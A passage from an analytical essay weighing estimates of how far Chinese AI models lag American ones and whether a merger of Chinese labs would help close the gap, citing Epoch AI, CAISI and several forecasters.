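Ahmed thinks Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter rules on rented compute, immature Chinese chips and measures against distillation. Anthropic's estimate of 12–24 months is for the gap that American policy might achieve by 2028, and the company would benefit from that policy. Chan, who testified to Congress in April 2026, said more cautiously that Chinese models lagged by "several months or more" and that a shortage of chips and capital was holding the labs back.

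Epoch AI's average gap of seven months remains the best starting point, because it covers several years and many kinds of test. The gap may well widen in 2027 if the new limits on rented chips hold, since Chinese labs are still using chips they got under looser rules. But China has several labs that could produce the next good model. When CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the domestic frontier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that having several such labs is China's main strength.

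How useful a merger would be depends on the size of the gap, which forecasters dispute. If Graylin is right, China would be risking a system that has almost caught up to gain two or three months. If the gap grows to 18 months, China would still be more than a year behind even with the extra chips from a merger. A merger would make the most difference if the gap were about six months and AGI were a year or two away, and even then only if the reorganisation went smoothly and the United States was slow to respond.
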